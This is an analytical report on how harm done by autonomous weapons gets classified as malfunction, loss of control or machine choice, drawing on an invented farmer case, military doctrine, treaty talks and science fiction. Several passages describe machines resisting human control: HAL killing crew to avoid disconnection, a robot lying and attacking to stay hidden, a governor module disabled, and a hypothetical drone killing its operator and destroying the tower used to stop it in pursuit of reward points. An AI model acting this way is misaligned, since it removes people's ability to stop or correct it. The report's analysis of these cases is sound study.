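# Malfunction, loss of control or machine choice: classifying harmful acts by autonomous weapons

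## Three questions to ask about a wrongful killing by a weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In July 2026, a Russian drone that picked its own target in the last stretch of its flight killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, as The Insider reported in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. When an autonomous weapon kills someone it should not have killed, people tend to give one of three explanations: the weapon malfunctioned, its operators lost control of it, or the machine chose to do it. More than one can be true of the same death, although people often treat them as rivals.

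The definition covers more than robots with artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts land mines as autonomous weapons in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), along with guns that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. A drone whose remote pilot makes every targeting decision falls outside the definition, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains.

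People still choose the kind of target an autonomous weapon attacks, and the area and hours in which it operates. The GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts that meets under a UN weapons convention, has drafted elements of a possible agreement. This draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human operator set the parameters of the target. The user still does not know in advance which person or object will set off a strike, or exactly when and where.

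Malfunctions complicate the definition of an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded in 2026 that its wording depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of what it was designed to do. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that definitions based on capability have a gap. A faulty weapon may be temporarily unable to select any target, so on a strict reading the rules would stop applying to it when it malfunctioned. They add the words "if properly functioning" to keep such a weapon within the definition.

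### The parts of the weapon

A sensor measures something in the weapon's surroundings, such as heat, light, shape or movement. A classifier is software that sorts those measurements into categories, such as "armed person" and "unarmed person". It usually produces a score, and the confidence threshold is the score above which the weapon treats the classification as settled. If engineers raise the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99, the weapon will spare more bystanders but miss more fighters. A classifier that gives a score of 0.90 may not be right nine times in ten, because its accuracy depends on how closely the battlefield resembles the images engineers used to train and test it.

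The control link is the connection, usually by radio, that people use to send the weapon orders and receive its reports. The objective is what the software works towards. In a mine, it amounts to a single rule about pressure on a plate. In a more elaborate weapon, it may be a numerical score, and a component called a planner compares possible courses of action and picks the one with the highest expected score. Autonomous systems in general select actions based on some assessment of their surroundings, usually in pursuit of goals that someone specified beforehand, according to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The weapon's picture of the situation is its assessment of its surroundings, right or wrong.

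The specification is the stated description of what the weapon should do, under what conditions and with what error rate. Suppose a specification allows the classifier to mistake one unarmed person in 2,000 for an armed one. A drone that classifies 40 farm workers a day will then make that mistake about once every 50 days. An army with 50 such drones, each over its own fields, should expect about one mistake a day even when every drone is within its specification.

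### The farmer with the spade

Invented cases are an accepted tool in this field. UNIDIR found scenario exercises effective for working out how the law applies to autonomous weapons. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) has since catalogued scenarios for use on land, at sea and in the air, leaving the legal conclusions to its users. The facts of an invented case are also known, which is rarely true of real incidents.

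An army guards a supply road beside farmland with a patrol drone that has orders to attack armed people within 300 metres of the road. The specification sets the threshold at 0.90 and accepts the error rate of one in 2,000. After selecting a target, the drone waits ten seconds before firing, during which an operator at the base can cancel the attack over the control link. Soon after dawn, the drone kills a farmer carrying a spade. These facts hold in each version below unless the version changes them.

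1. The broken camera. A hard landing the day before knocked the lens out of focus. The specification requires a sharp image, and on a sharp image the classifier would have labelled the farmer correctly. On the blurred one it labels the spade a rifle.
2. The classifier error. The camera works. Low sun catches the spade handle, and the classifier gives the farmer a score of 0.93 as an armed person. Tests afterwards confirm that the classifier makes this mistake less often than once in 2,000 cases.
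3. The takeover. An enemy unit has stolen the key that marks orders as genuine. It locks the operator out and designates the farmer as the target. The drone accepts the order, as its specification requires for any order with a valid key.
4. The lost recall. Fighters have been burying bombs beside the road after dark, so the drone's orders for the night are to attack anyone digging there. Before dawn, when farmers start work, the base sends a recall order. Jamming blocks it. The specification tells the drone to continue with its last orders if the link goes silent, and the farmer starts to dig.
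5. The planner. The drone's objective gives it points for every hour in which nobody comes near the road. Its picture of the situation is accurate: an unarmed man with a spade, who crosses the road every day. The planner calculates that killing him will earn more points than circling overhead. The specification consists of the objective and a list of flight limits, and its drafters never thought to exclude unarmed people.
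6. The commander. The drone has the order to attack anyone digging, this time by day. The commander knows that farmers dig beside the road every morning, and launches it anyway.

The farmer dies in every version, and a witness on the ground might not be able to tell them apart.

### Putting the questions

Did the weapon meet its specification? A malfunction is behaviour that departs from the specification, as when the camera broke. The classifier error was not a malfunction, because the army had specified how often it would tolerate this mistake and the drone stayed within that limit, though many people would say that a drone that takes a spade for a rifle has malfunctioned. If the limit was too generous, the farmer's death was the result of a design error, which is harm done by a weapon that met its specification, where the cause was a wrong or incomplete specification. If the limit was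 defensible, the death resulted from a risk the army had accepted, and none of the usual labels quite fits it.

Philosophers of technology classify failures differently. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish dysfunction, where a thing fails to do what it is supposed to do, from misfunction, where it does its job but at least occasionally also has unintended and undesirable effects. By this definition, a drone that reliably finds fighters but occasionally kills a farmer misfunctions, even if its owners accepted that error rate. Floridi and colleagues also argue that software cannot dysfunction at all, because its failures trace back to design errors. de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument depends on two presuppositions about the nature of software and the work of the people who make it, one of which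 they call "complete control". The dispute matters here mainly because the same failure can go by different names. If a programmer's slip makes the drone depart from its specification, Floridi and colleagues would call this a design error. This report calls it a malfunction, because it judges the weapon against its specification, and reserves "design error" for cases where the weapon did what the specification required.

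Could a responsible person have directed or stopped it? Loss of control is a state in which the responsible people can no longer direct or stop the weapon, whatever the cause. The takeover qualifies even though someone else controlled the weapon, and so does the lost recall, where no one did. The question is about people's ability to act on the weapon, so the answer can be no even when every component works to specification. It can also be yes when the operator had little time or information to decide whether to intervene. According to the ICRC, human operators who can intervene supervise almost all autonomous weapons in use today. The operator in the broken-camera version could also have cancelled the attack, but had only ten seconds and the same blurred image that caused the classifier's error.

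Did the harm follow from what the weapon was pursuing? Harm counts as machine choice if it follows from the goals and picture of the situation on which the weapon acts. Whether this is choice in the moral sense is disputed. Lundgren and Wood hold that machines have so far only executed processes and never made choices, and the ICRC insists that the decision to carry out an attack is always a human one. We can accept either position and still ask what the weapon was pursuing, because software doesn't need a will to have a goal.

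A rough test is to ask whether the weapon would still have fired if it had represented the situation accurately. The drone with the broken camera and the drone with the classifier error would not have fired, because killing a farmer did not serve the goal of attacking armed people. The drone with the planner would still have fired, because its representation was already accurate.

| Version | Did the weapon meet its specification? | Could a responsible person have directed or stopped it? | Did the harm follow from what the weapon was pursuing? | Labels |
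|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken camera | No | Yes, in principle | Only because of a false picture | Malfunction |
| Classifier error | Yes | Yes, in principle | Only because of a false picture | Design error, if the accepted rate was too high |
| Takeover | Yes | No | Yes, but the enemy had set the target | Loss of control; deliberate human choice by the enemy |
| Lost recall | Yes | No | Yes, under orders that had gone out of date | Loss of control; design error, if the drone should have turned back |
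| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Machine choice; design error |
| Commander | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the commander expected | Deliberate human choice |

A small change to the story would change the entries in the last column. If the planner's specification had said "never attack unarmed people", the same killing would be a malfunction as well as a machine choice. If the control link had also been jammed at that moment, all three of the familiar labels would apply. UNIDIR's paper quotes a definition of machine-learning accidents, from Amodei and colleagues, that includes harm from specifying the wrong objective. One person can therefore call an event the machine's choice and another call it an accident without either having the facts wrong.

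Some rows in the table have a "yes" for the third question but are not labelled "machine choice", which is a judgement call. Taken literally, the definition also fits the cases of the lost recall and the commander, because the drone was pursuing people who dig and the farmer was digging. The table omits the label there because people had already picked diggers as the target, so it would add no information. The label is informative in the planner's case because no one had picked out farmers, or any unarmed people, and the software arrived at the killing as a means to its score.

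That leaves the commander, who could use the three familiar explanations to avoid blame. The weapon and the link both worked. Deliberate human choice means that a person intended the wrongful harm, or foresaw it and used the weapon anyway. The commander need not have wanted the farmer dead.

### The duties in the background, and why the label matters

A killing is wrongful in law if it violates international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Its principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and presumes in case of doubt that a person is a civilian. Its rules on precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to minimize harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. These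 duties bind states and people, and the GGE on LAWS states that they do not bind machines.

For an autonomous weapon, most of this work has to happen before launch, because afterwards the weapon selects the targets. The ICRC says it would be an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. By the same reasoning, the commander's launch over a field of digging farmers would be indiscriminate. The ICRC also expects users to consider the risk of error, malfunction and tampering beforehand, so their conduct still matters when an investigator finds a broken lens or a stolen key.

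The label still affects what happens next. If the lens was broken, investigators check the maintenance records and other drones that have had hard landings. If the classifier made an error within the accepted rate, they turn to whoever accepted that rate, and the problem concerns every drone of that type, including those that have not yet killed anyone. The label also affects who should answer for the death, whether the army may launch the drone again tomorrow, and whether the farmer's country may treat the killing as an attack. A commander under investigation therefore has reason to hope the camera was broken, while the company that built the drone would prefer a finding that the commander was at fault.

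## How fiction poses the question

The narrator of Martha Wells's novella *Artificial Condition* (2018), which calls itself Murderbot, is a security construct, a guard built from machine parts and cloned human tissue. About 35,000 hours before the story begins, 57 people died at a mine where it was on duty, and it believes that it killed them. It remembers only fragments because its owners purged the rest of its memory of the event. It has disabled its governor module, the component that enforces its owners' rules, but isn't sure whether it did so before or after the killings.

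Murderbot can think of two explanations. Either it malfunctioned, killed its clients and then hacked the module, or it hacked the module to kill them. ART, the artificial intelligence that pilots a research ship, replies that the first question is whether the killings happened at all. If they did, Murderbot may have caused them, or an outside influence may have used Murderbot to do it, in which case ART wants to know why, and who benefited. ART also sees a problem with the second explanation. If the company knew that a construct had hacked its own module to kill people, it should have checked the module regularly ever since, and it would have found the present hack.

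Murderbot finds the answer at the abandoned mine. A rival mining operation had hidden malware in an update for the mine's ComfortUnits, constructs that provide sex and company. The rival wanted the malware to jump to the hauling machines and shut them down long enough for its own shipment to reach the cargo transport first. Instead the malware jumped to the central security system, and from there to every security unit, bot and drone. It left the ComfortUnits unharmed, and they noticed that the security units were not coordinating and were also attacking each other. This is poor evidence for a revolt, since rebels would presumably have fought on the same side. The ComfortUnits died trying to reset the security system by hand.

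So the killings came before the hack, and Murderbot's first explanation was closer to the truth, though it left out the people who caused the malfunction. By the definitions used for the farmer with the spade, the massacre was a malfunction and a loss of control, not a machine choice. Asking who benefited, as ART did, would have led an investigator to the rival mine, although it had only wanted a delay and gained nothing from the deaths.

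### What the governor module blocks

Murderbot cannot clear itself just by showing that its governor module was working on the day. In *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, a chapter on Wells's series, the literary scholar Slocombe and the computer scientist Dennis (2021) explain why by separating three stages of an action. A machine conceives of an act as a possible solution to a problem, desires it as the preferred solution, and then performs it. A governor module could intervene at any of the three stages.

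Suppose a unit kills someone. If its module stops it from conceiving of murder, the unit cannot already have wanted to kill, and the investigator should look for a broken part or an intruder. If the module blocks only the act, the unit may have wanted the victim dead for years, and a fault in the module let it act. The death would then result from both a malfunction of the module and a choice by the rest of the machine.

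Wells's module appears to be of the second kind. Slocombe and Dennis point to a ComfortUnit that wants to kill its owner, Tlacey, even though its module is engaged. Tlacey knows this but keeps the unit, trusting the module to restrain it. The unit can't attack Tlacey, but it can ask Murderbot for help, so the module doesn't prevent it from seeking the same result indirectly. Murderbot was also able to disable its own module. In other scenes the module punishes a unit after it misbehaves, which makes sense only if the unit could have done otherwise.

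Slocombe and Dennis conclude that Murderbot killed people but is not culpable, because the malware left it with no mind to decide its actions. They contrast it with the ComfortUnits, which, without orders, chose to walk into the massacre to save whoever was left. In an earlier book, Murderbot says the company tried to fix the problem by installing a new governor module. It is hard to see how this would have kept out malware that arrived through the security system.

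The module has a counterpart in real research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor. It would also act at the last stage, by vetoing a weapon's proposed targets. Slocombe and Dennis cite a warning by the roboticists Vanderelst and Winfield that putting all of a machine's ethics into one simple module creates a single point of failure and an obvious target for hackers.

### A glitch, a secret and a hidden robot

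In Paul Verhoeven's film *RoboCop* (1987), a company demonstrates its new police robot, ED-209, to the board. A junior executive points a pistol at it, and the robot orders him to drop the gun. He drops it, but the robot goes on counting down and shoots him dead while technicians fail to shut it off. Dick Jones, the executive in charge, calls this a glitch. The robot did fail to do what its makers had said it would, but calling the death a glitch leaves out human decisions, such as who loaded a prototype with live ammunition for a meeting. Jones later says that he had a military sale guaranteed and did not care whether the robot worked, which means he had knowingly accepted the risk of a malfunction.

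HAL, the computer that runs the spacecraft in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound. When the astronauts Frank Poole and Dave Bowman discuss disconnecting HAL, it kills Poole and three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back on board. The film leaves the reason unclear. Arthur C. Clarke's novel attributes HAL's behavior to conflicting orders to give the astronauts accurate information and to hide the mission's purpose from them. In the sequel, *2010* (1984), HAL's designer traces the secrecy order to officials in Washington and declares that HAL was not at fault.

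Even given this conflict, HAL's killings can be read in two ways. Clarke compares HAL to a neurotic who makes mistakes but would deny them, which suggests a breakdown. The science fiction magazine Reactor treats the killings as a solution, because HAL no longer has to lie to the crew if the crew is dead. On this reading, HAL resembles the patrol drone whose planner killed a farmer to gain points. Either way, whoever wrote the orders made a design error by giving HAL two requirements that it could not meet together.

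In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (republished by the MIT Press in 2020), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers whether HAL is to blame. Under Anglo-American law, courts look for *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which may consist of a purpose, a belief or mere negligence. Dennett thinks that ordinary programs already have purposes and beliefs of a sort. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was an "intentional system", one whose moves we can predict and explain by attributing beliefs and desires to it. To be morally responsible, an agent must also have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Deep Blue showed little sign of these, but HAL shows some, for instance when it remarks that it cannot rid itself of a suspicion about the mission.

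That makes HAL a candidate for blame, so Dennett goes through the usual excuses. HAL may have been insane, because of a blown fuse or the stresses of the mission. Its training may have amounted to brainwashing, if it left HAL unable to respond to reasons. Or HAL may have acted under duress, because it expected to be disconnected and took this for something like death. Dennett calls duress the opposite of the other excuses, since it applies to an agent that can reason properly and has an overwhelming reason to do harm. The excuses correspond fairly well to explanations of a weapon's behaviour. Insanity is close to malfunction and brainwashing to outside influence, while duress implies that the machine chose.

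Dennett does not reach a verdict, though he is willing to argue duress in court. He thinks Bowman's plan was not murder, because someone could have put HAL's memory back. But HAL may not have understood this, and its trainers may be to blame for not explaining it. Duress is a better defence for killing Poole than for killing the three sleeping crew members, who had threatened nobody. For those three deaths, HAL's lawyer would need Dennett's other argument, that HAL put the mission above everything, as a devoted human officer might.

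Isaac Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947) is about identifying a culprit. Asimov's robots normally obey a First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. At a research base where people work near mild radiation, robots kept rushing in to rescue them and being destroyed, so the managers had some robots made without the clause on inaction. An annoyed researcher tells one of these to get lost, and it obeys literally by hiding among 62 robots that look identical but have the full law.

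Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, interviews all of them and learns nothing, because the hidden robot lies. She then stages accidents to see which robot fails to rescue a person. These tests also fail, in one case because the hidden robot has persuaded the others that a rescue would be pointless. In the test that works, Calvin puts herself in apparent danger and tells the robots that any radiation between them and her would destroy them before they could help. The radiation is harmless infrared. Only the modified robot has learned on the base to tell infrared from deadly gamma rays, so it alone gets up to save her.

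Calvin's test identifies the robot by something it knows and the others do not, rather than by disobedience. A machine good at imitating obedience could hardly have prepared for that. The robot's supposed rebellion began with an order that it followed too literally, and with managers who had secretly weakened its law. Once discovered, however, it attacks Calvin to keep its secret. The label "machine choice" fits that attack but is a poor description of how the trouble started.

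### Whether fiction shapes opinion

Paul Scharre, who writes about military technology, has said he is struck by "how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons" (quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS, 2018). Supporters of the weapons often accuse campaigners of using the phrase "killer robots" to frighten the public.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested both ideas in a survey experiment that they published in 2018 and summarised for the politics site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and the other half afterwards. If thinking about such films makes people more hostile to the weapons, the first half should have been more hostile.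 They also varied the wording, so that some people read about "killer robots".

They found that neither the order of the questions nor their wording had a significant effect in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had reported the same about the wording in 2013. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened this tendency, but only among the most devoted fans. Few respondents cited science fiction when asked to explain their fears in their own words.

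This is decent evidence against the charge of scaremongering by vocabulary, but weaker evidence that fiction has no influence. A reminder of *The Terminator* adds little for someone who has known about it for decades, and the study had no comparison group that had never heard of it. With about 500 people in each half, a comparison of simple for-or-against answers would also often miss a shift of less than about nine percentage points. Young and Carpenter also couldn't randomise which films people had watched, so the results for fans may reflect that people who already worry about machines watch more films about them.

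In a later study, *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 500 people in each of four countries whether popular culture had influenced their thinking on regulation. In India 57% said it had, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% of Japanese respondents were unsure. When asked how it had influenced them, between 42% (in the United States) and 76% (in Japan) said they did not know. People are not very good at reporting what has shaped their opinions, and Bode and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

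More usefully, Bode and colleagues found that respondents' major worries included malfunction and misuse by malicious humans, as well as machines rising up. They suggest that the Terminator image may matter less than is widely assumed. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone people believed the weapons to be compared with human-operated systems. Together, these results suggest that much of the public fears malfunction at least as much as machines that choose to do harm.

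### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulation to a conference of the Royal Aeronautical Society in London. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. When its trainers took points away for that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it from striking.

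The society published a summary of the talk, and the story spread around the world as an account of a real test, but no such test had taken place. An Air Force spokesperson said on June 2 that the scenario "was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton said that he had misspoken, and that no experiment was needed to see that the outcome was plausible.

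Everyone who passed the story on had skipped ART's first question, whether the event had happened. The story resembled familiar film plots, but people also had reason to believe it because Hamilton, an Air Force colonel, had told it as fact. Headlines about a rogue drone also obscured Hamilton's point. His imaginary drone pursued exactly the score its trainers had given it, so the trainers had made a design error, and the remedy would start with them.

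### Rebellion and the order of questions

Critics complain that science fiction teaches people to see rebellion as the main danger. Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, applies this complaint to defence officials, whom the public surveys do not cover. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and wondered how anyone would know what was in such a machine's mind. Reynolds worries that such talk draws attention away from the duller systems that already process data and help to select targets. It may also encourage an arms race, since no side wants to be without such machines if its rivals have them.

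Audiences can see a rebellion where a film does not clearly show one. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a knife held by the robot Kyoko wounds Nathan, the robot's inventor. Several scholars have written that Kyoko stabbed him, but Slocombe and Dennis think he stepped backwards onto the blade, and that Kyoko may only have been following another robot's instruction to stand there with it.

One reply is that the complaint describes only part of the genre. Carpenter noted in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) that friendly killer robots are common in American science fiction and that nobody seems to mind them. This answers the charge that fiction is biased against machines, but not that it dwells on their characters, because a loyal Terminator draws as much attention to what the machine wants as a murderous one does.

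Good stories teach people to ask about the machine's wishes last. ART first asks whether there was a killing, then whether someone else was behind it. Calvin's case results from an altered law and a careless order, and HAL's from a secret that officials told it to keep. *Weaponized AI Narratives* (2026), which compares fictional weapons with existing ones, treats science fiction as speculative modelling. These plots work as models because each one separates causes that would look alike to a witness.

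These fictional cases are unusually neat models, though. Wells had decided what happened at the mine before Murderbot went to look, and she left it a record to find. She also gave the suspect a mind, so readers care a great deal whether Murderbot is innocent. An army that asks whether its patrol drone is innocent has probably stopped asking about the people who specified, maintained and deployed it.

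## How military doctrine and diplomacy describe the problem

The Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The best-known version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced it. Unlike Wells or Kubrick, the directive attributes intentions only to people. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, thought the revision did not radically change the policy. That seems fair of the policy as a whole, but several small wording changes affect how an investigator would describe a killing.

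The directive allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each strike. Someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own. The directive does not cover mines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons.

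### Failure and unintended engagement

The glossary of the Pentagon's directive defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or a system's inability "to perform as intended or designed". It lists about a dozen possible causes. Some lie with the system and its users: human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, poor communications and coding errors. Others are enemy actions, such as cyberattacks, tampering with the supply chain, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding the weapon false signals). The last is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The directive does not define "malfunction", but it lists coding errors separately, so the Pentagon seems to use the term more narrowly than this report does, perhaps mainly for broken hardware.

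The "or" in "intended or designed" means that design errors count as failures, because a weapon can work exactly as designed and still not do what people intended. Three of the six versions of the farmer's death have causes on the list: the broken camera, the takeover and the lost recall. The planner version also counts as a failure, because the army presumably never intended its drone to shoot unarmed people.

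The classifier error is harder to categorize. The drone performed as designed, since its designers had accepted one such mistake in 2,000, but nobody intended it to shoot a farmer. The Pentagon's 2023 version explains, as the 2012 version did not, that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. A wrongful death can therefore count as a failure and still fall within a level of risk that officials accepted beforehand.

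An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It includes collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when and against whom its members may use force. The directive aims to prevent unintended engagements by reducing the failures that cause them. The 2012 definition covered only force that had resulted in damage. The 2023 definition omits that condition, so a shot at the farmer that missed would probably count now.

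Neither term helps much in classifying the case of the commander who launched the drone over a field of digging farmers. The weapon did not fail. The commander could also say that the farmers were never the intended targets, because the definition depends on what people intended and does not mention what they foresaw. A lawyer might still bring the case under the definition as unacceptable collateral damage, but calling it an "unintended engagement" would be too lenient on the commander.

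### From lost control to interference

In 2012 the Pentagon wanted to prevent unintended engagements and loss of control. The drafters wrote of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" in three places, but left out the unauthorized parties in eight others. Both phrases cover the takeover, in which an enemy had stolen the key, but only the shorter one also covers a weapon that nobody controls.

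The 2023 version drops both phrases and refers instead to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". This wording also covers an enemy who feeds a drone false positions without ever commanding it, but it excludes cases in which no one interferes. The lost recall still qualifies, but only because an enemy jammed the link. If a storm had blocked the same order, the event would be a failure caused by poor communications, and the directive would have no separate term for the fact that nobody could stop the drone.

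The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting their own targets if communications failed. Such weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2023 version has no equivalent rule. The rule would not have saved the farmer, because the patrol drone was fully autonomous, but another requirement might have. Under both versions, a weapon must complete its engagements within the time its commanders intended, break off, or ask an operator for further input. The 2023 version adds a limit on the area. A drone built to meet the time limit would have stopped attacking diggers when the night's orders expired.

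### How the Pentagon would classify a machine's choice

Both versions of the directive attribute intentions only to commanders, operators and designers, and describe what weapons do as behaviour, which may be unintended. The closest term to machine choice is "unanticipated emergent behavior", which testers must look for before the military fields a weapon. The 2012 version attributed such behaviour to the effects of complex environments on the system. The 2023 version omits that explanation, so the term could also cover behaviour that comes from the software's own objective.

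The revision also redefined target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, where it had been the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. The weapon does the same thing under either definition, but the newer one makes it sound less like deciding and more like recognizing what is already there.

The planner's killing of the farmer and the killing by the drone with the blurred lens would therefore both count as failures that led to an unintended engagement. This makes sense for a policy on testing, because engineers have to prevent both events and need not settle whether software can choose. An investigator would need to distinguish them, though, because a new lens would fix the drone but not the planner.

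Other American doctrine comes closer to describing machine choice. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished revision of the military's targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The directive itself does not require a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service's reading shows.

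### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. He did so in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which aims to speed up the military's use of AI. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, especially if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. No new version appears to have been published by early December 2026. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same deadline, and some of the new guidance may never become public.

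Outsiders have suggested what the update should contain. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive currently covers only weapon systems. If a program at headquarters picks the wrong person and a drone hits that person as instructed, the drone has worked correctly and the error lies in software that the directive may not cover.

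The memorandum contains definitions that the drafters of a new directive may borrow. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Neither version of the directive has a term like steerability. The three terms correspond roughly to whether a weapon met its specification, whether anyone could have stopped it, and what it was pursuing. The drone with the planner would satisfy all three definitions, because it performed as its specification required, its operator could have cancelled the attack, and it pursued the objective that people had given it. The definitions do not cover whether that objective was good.

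The memorandum also addresses the risk of losing control to the companies that supply the software. It requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which the military depends, or materially modify it without official approval. This requirement followed a dispute earlier in 2026. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon regards such a safeguard as a way to lose control, although the company might see it as a means of keeping control.

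### Britain and China

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* noted in March 2026 that international forums had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Britain and China have both used far stricter definitions than the United States has, and the choice of definition changes which events count as acts of an autonomous weapon.

British military doctrine of 2011, repeated in 2017, described an autonomous system as one capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system could decide among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be. This definition allows for machine choice, since a system that understands what its commander wants could misunderstand it, or understand it and do something else. But no existing weapon met the standard. The patrol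 drone would have counted as automated rather than autonomous in all six versions, and its mistakes as those of an ordinary machine.

Britain has since moved away from this approach. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a test based on what people do rather than on the weapon's ability to understand. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined the following year, partly because it was concerned that a fixed definition would not suit a fast-changing technology.

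China made loss of control part of its definition. In a 2018 paper for the GGE on LAWS, it listed five basic characteristics of the weapons under discussion:

- lethality;
- the absence of human control throughout the task;
- the impossibility of terminating the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate effects;
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

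In 2022, China used the same characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and it classed highly autonomous weapons that remain under human control as acceptable.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, very few weapons qualify. The patrol drone does not, even when the recall order is lost, because its builders gave it a way to stop and jamming blocked it only temporarily. Many land mines come closer to qualifying than most drones, and fail mainly because they cannot learn. Few armies would want a weapon that they could never switch off and that kept acquiring new abilities, so China could support a ban on such weapons and give up little. The last characteristic is still unusual in official texts, because it describes a weapon that comes to act in ways its makers did not expect without breaking or falling into enemy hands.

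### What states have agreed

Despite these differences, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the GGE on LAWS meets, endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Under the same principle, states should consider this throughout a weapon's life cycle, so responsibility can extend beyond the operator to the people who design, test and buy the weapon.

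The principle limits what may follow from a finding that a machine chose to act, but does not settle whether a machine can choose. An investigator who concludes that the planner chose to kill the farmer must still ask who wrote its objective and who approved it. The principle does not specify who is responsible or guarantee that anyone did something blameworthy. Under another of the eleven principles, policymakers should not anthropomorphize the technology, which rules out most of the previous section's stories as models for policy.

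On 5 September 2026, the group ended three more years of work by adopting a set of elements for a possible instrument. The convention's 128 parties agreed to the non-binding text by consensus, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Human Rights Watch says the text characterizes lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

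Late changes weakened the text, and Human Rights Watch names the United States and Russia among the states that insisted on them. Earlier drafts covered all international law, but the final version covers only international humanitarian law. It drops references to ethical considerations and to design and development, the stages at which people make most design errors. It also omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

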